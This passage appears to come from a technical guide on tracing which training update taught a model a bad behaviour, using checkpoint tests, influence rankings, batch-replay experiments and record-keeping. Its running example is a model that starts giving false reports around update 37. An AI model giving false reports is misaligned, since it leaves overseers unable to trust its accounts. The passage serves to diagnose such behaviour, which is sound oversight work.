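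Traceprop also doesn't record how later updates changed an example's effect, so its scores for batch 37 would have the same weakness as TracIn's. The lineage may be more useful than the scores because it would let the operators group examples by source. In both preference-training cases above, the source explained more than any ranking of examples did. Nautiyal tested scores for whole sources only on tables of financial, criminal-justice and marketing data, where the scores beat a simple baseline on three of four datasets.

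### A working order

The operators should start by testing every tenth checkpoint with prompts from the incident, including variations in format, and plotting the results. In the running example, the false reports appear between checkpoints 30 and 40. Four more tests point to update 37, but if false reports are rare and the results noisy, the operators may only be confident that the responsible update is one of those ten.

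Next they rank the 1,000 examples in that window by searching for the wording, having a language model read the batches, and computing probe or influence scores from the checkpoints inside the window. Exact methods such as MAGIC are most reliable here because their successful tests covered about as many steps as one update. Any ranking should pass the checks in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, starting with the comparison to gradient size.

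Short replays can check the ranking. Leaving out each of batches 31 to 40 in turn and stopping at checkpoint 40 takes 45 updates, or less than 35 minutes at SEAL's speed. Continuing all ten replays to θ₂₀₀ would take 1,645 updates. The operators therefore run the full test, with its controls and seeds, only for the batch that stands out. If none does, they should suspect a gradual cause, the release of something learned earlier, or a flaw in the pipeline.

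Each step depends on records that the operators have to keep from the first update:

| Step | Records |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint search | weights at regular intervals, test prompts, sampling settings, earlier test results |
| Ranking | full text of every example, which update used it, checkpoints near that update |
| Replay with recorded batches | full text in order, checkpoints with optimizer state, learning rates, random seeds, software versions |
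| Replay with new batches | all of the above, plus the writing prompts, source material, filters and their decisions, and the model version that wrote each example |

The weights take the most space. Saving them after every update would take 2.8 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and saving full checkpoints, which include optimizer state, would take about 17 terabytes. Saving a full checkpoint only after every tenth update reduces the 17 terabytes to 1.7, and the operators can rebuild the other checkpoints from the log if their training program is exactly repeatable.

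The training text takes up far less space than the checkpoints, but it is the worst thing to lose. If a log holds only identifiers or hashes, the operators can usually find a web page or public dataset again, but there is no other copy of text that the model wrote for its own training. Regenerating that text produces the same words only if every random choice and rounding error repeats.
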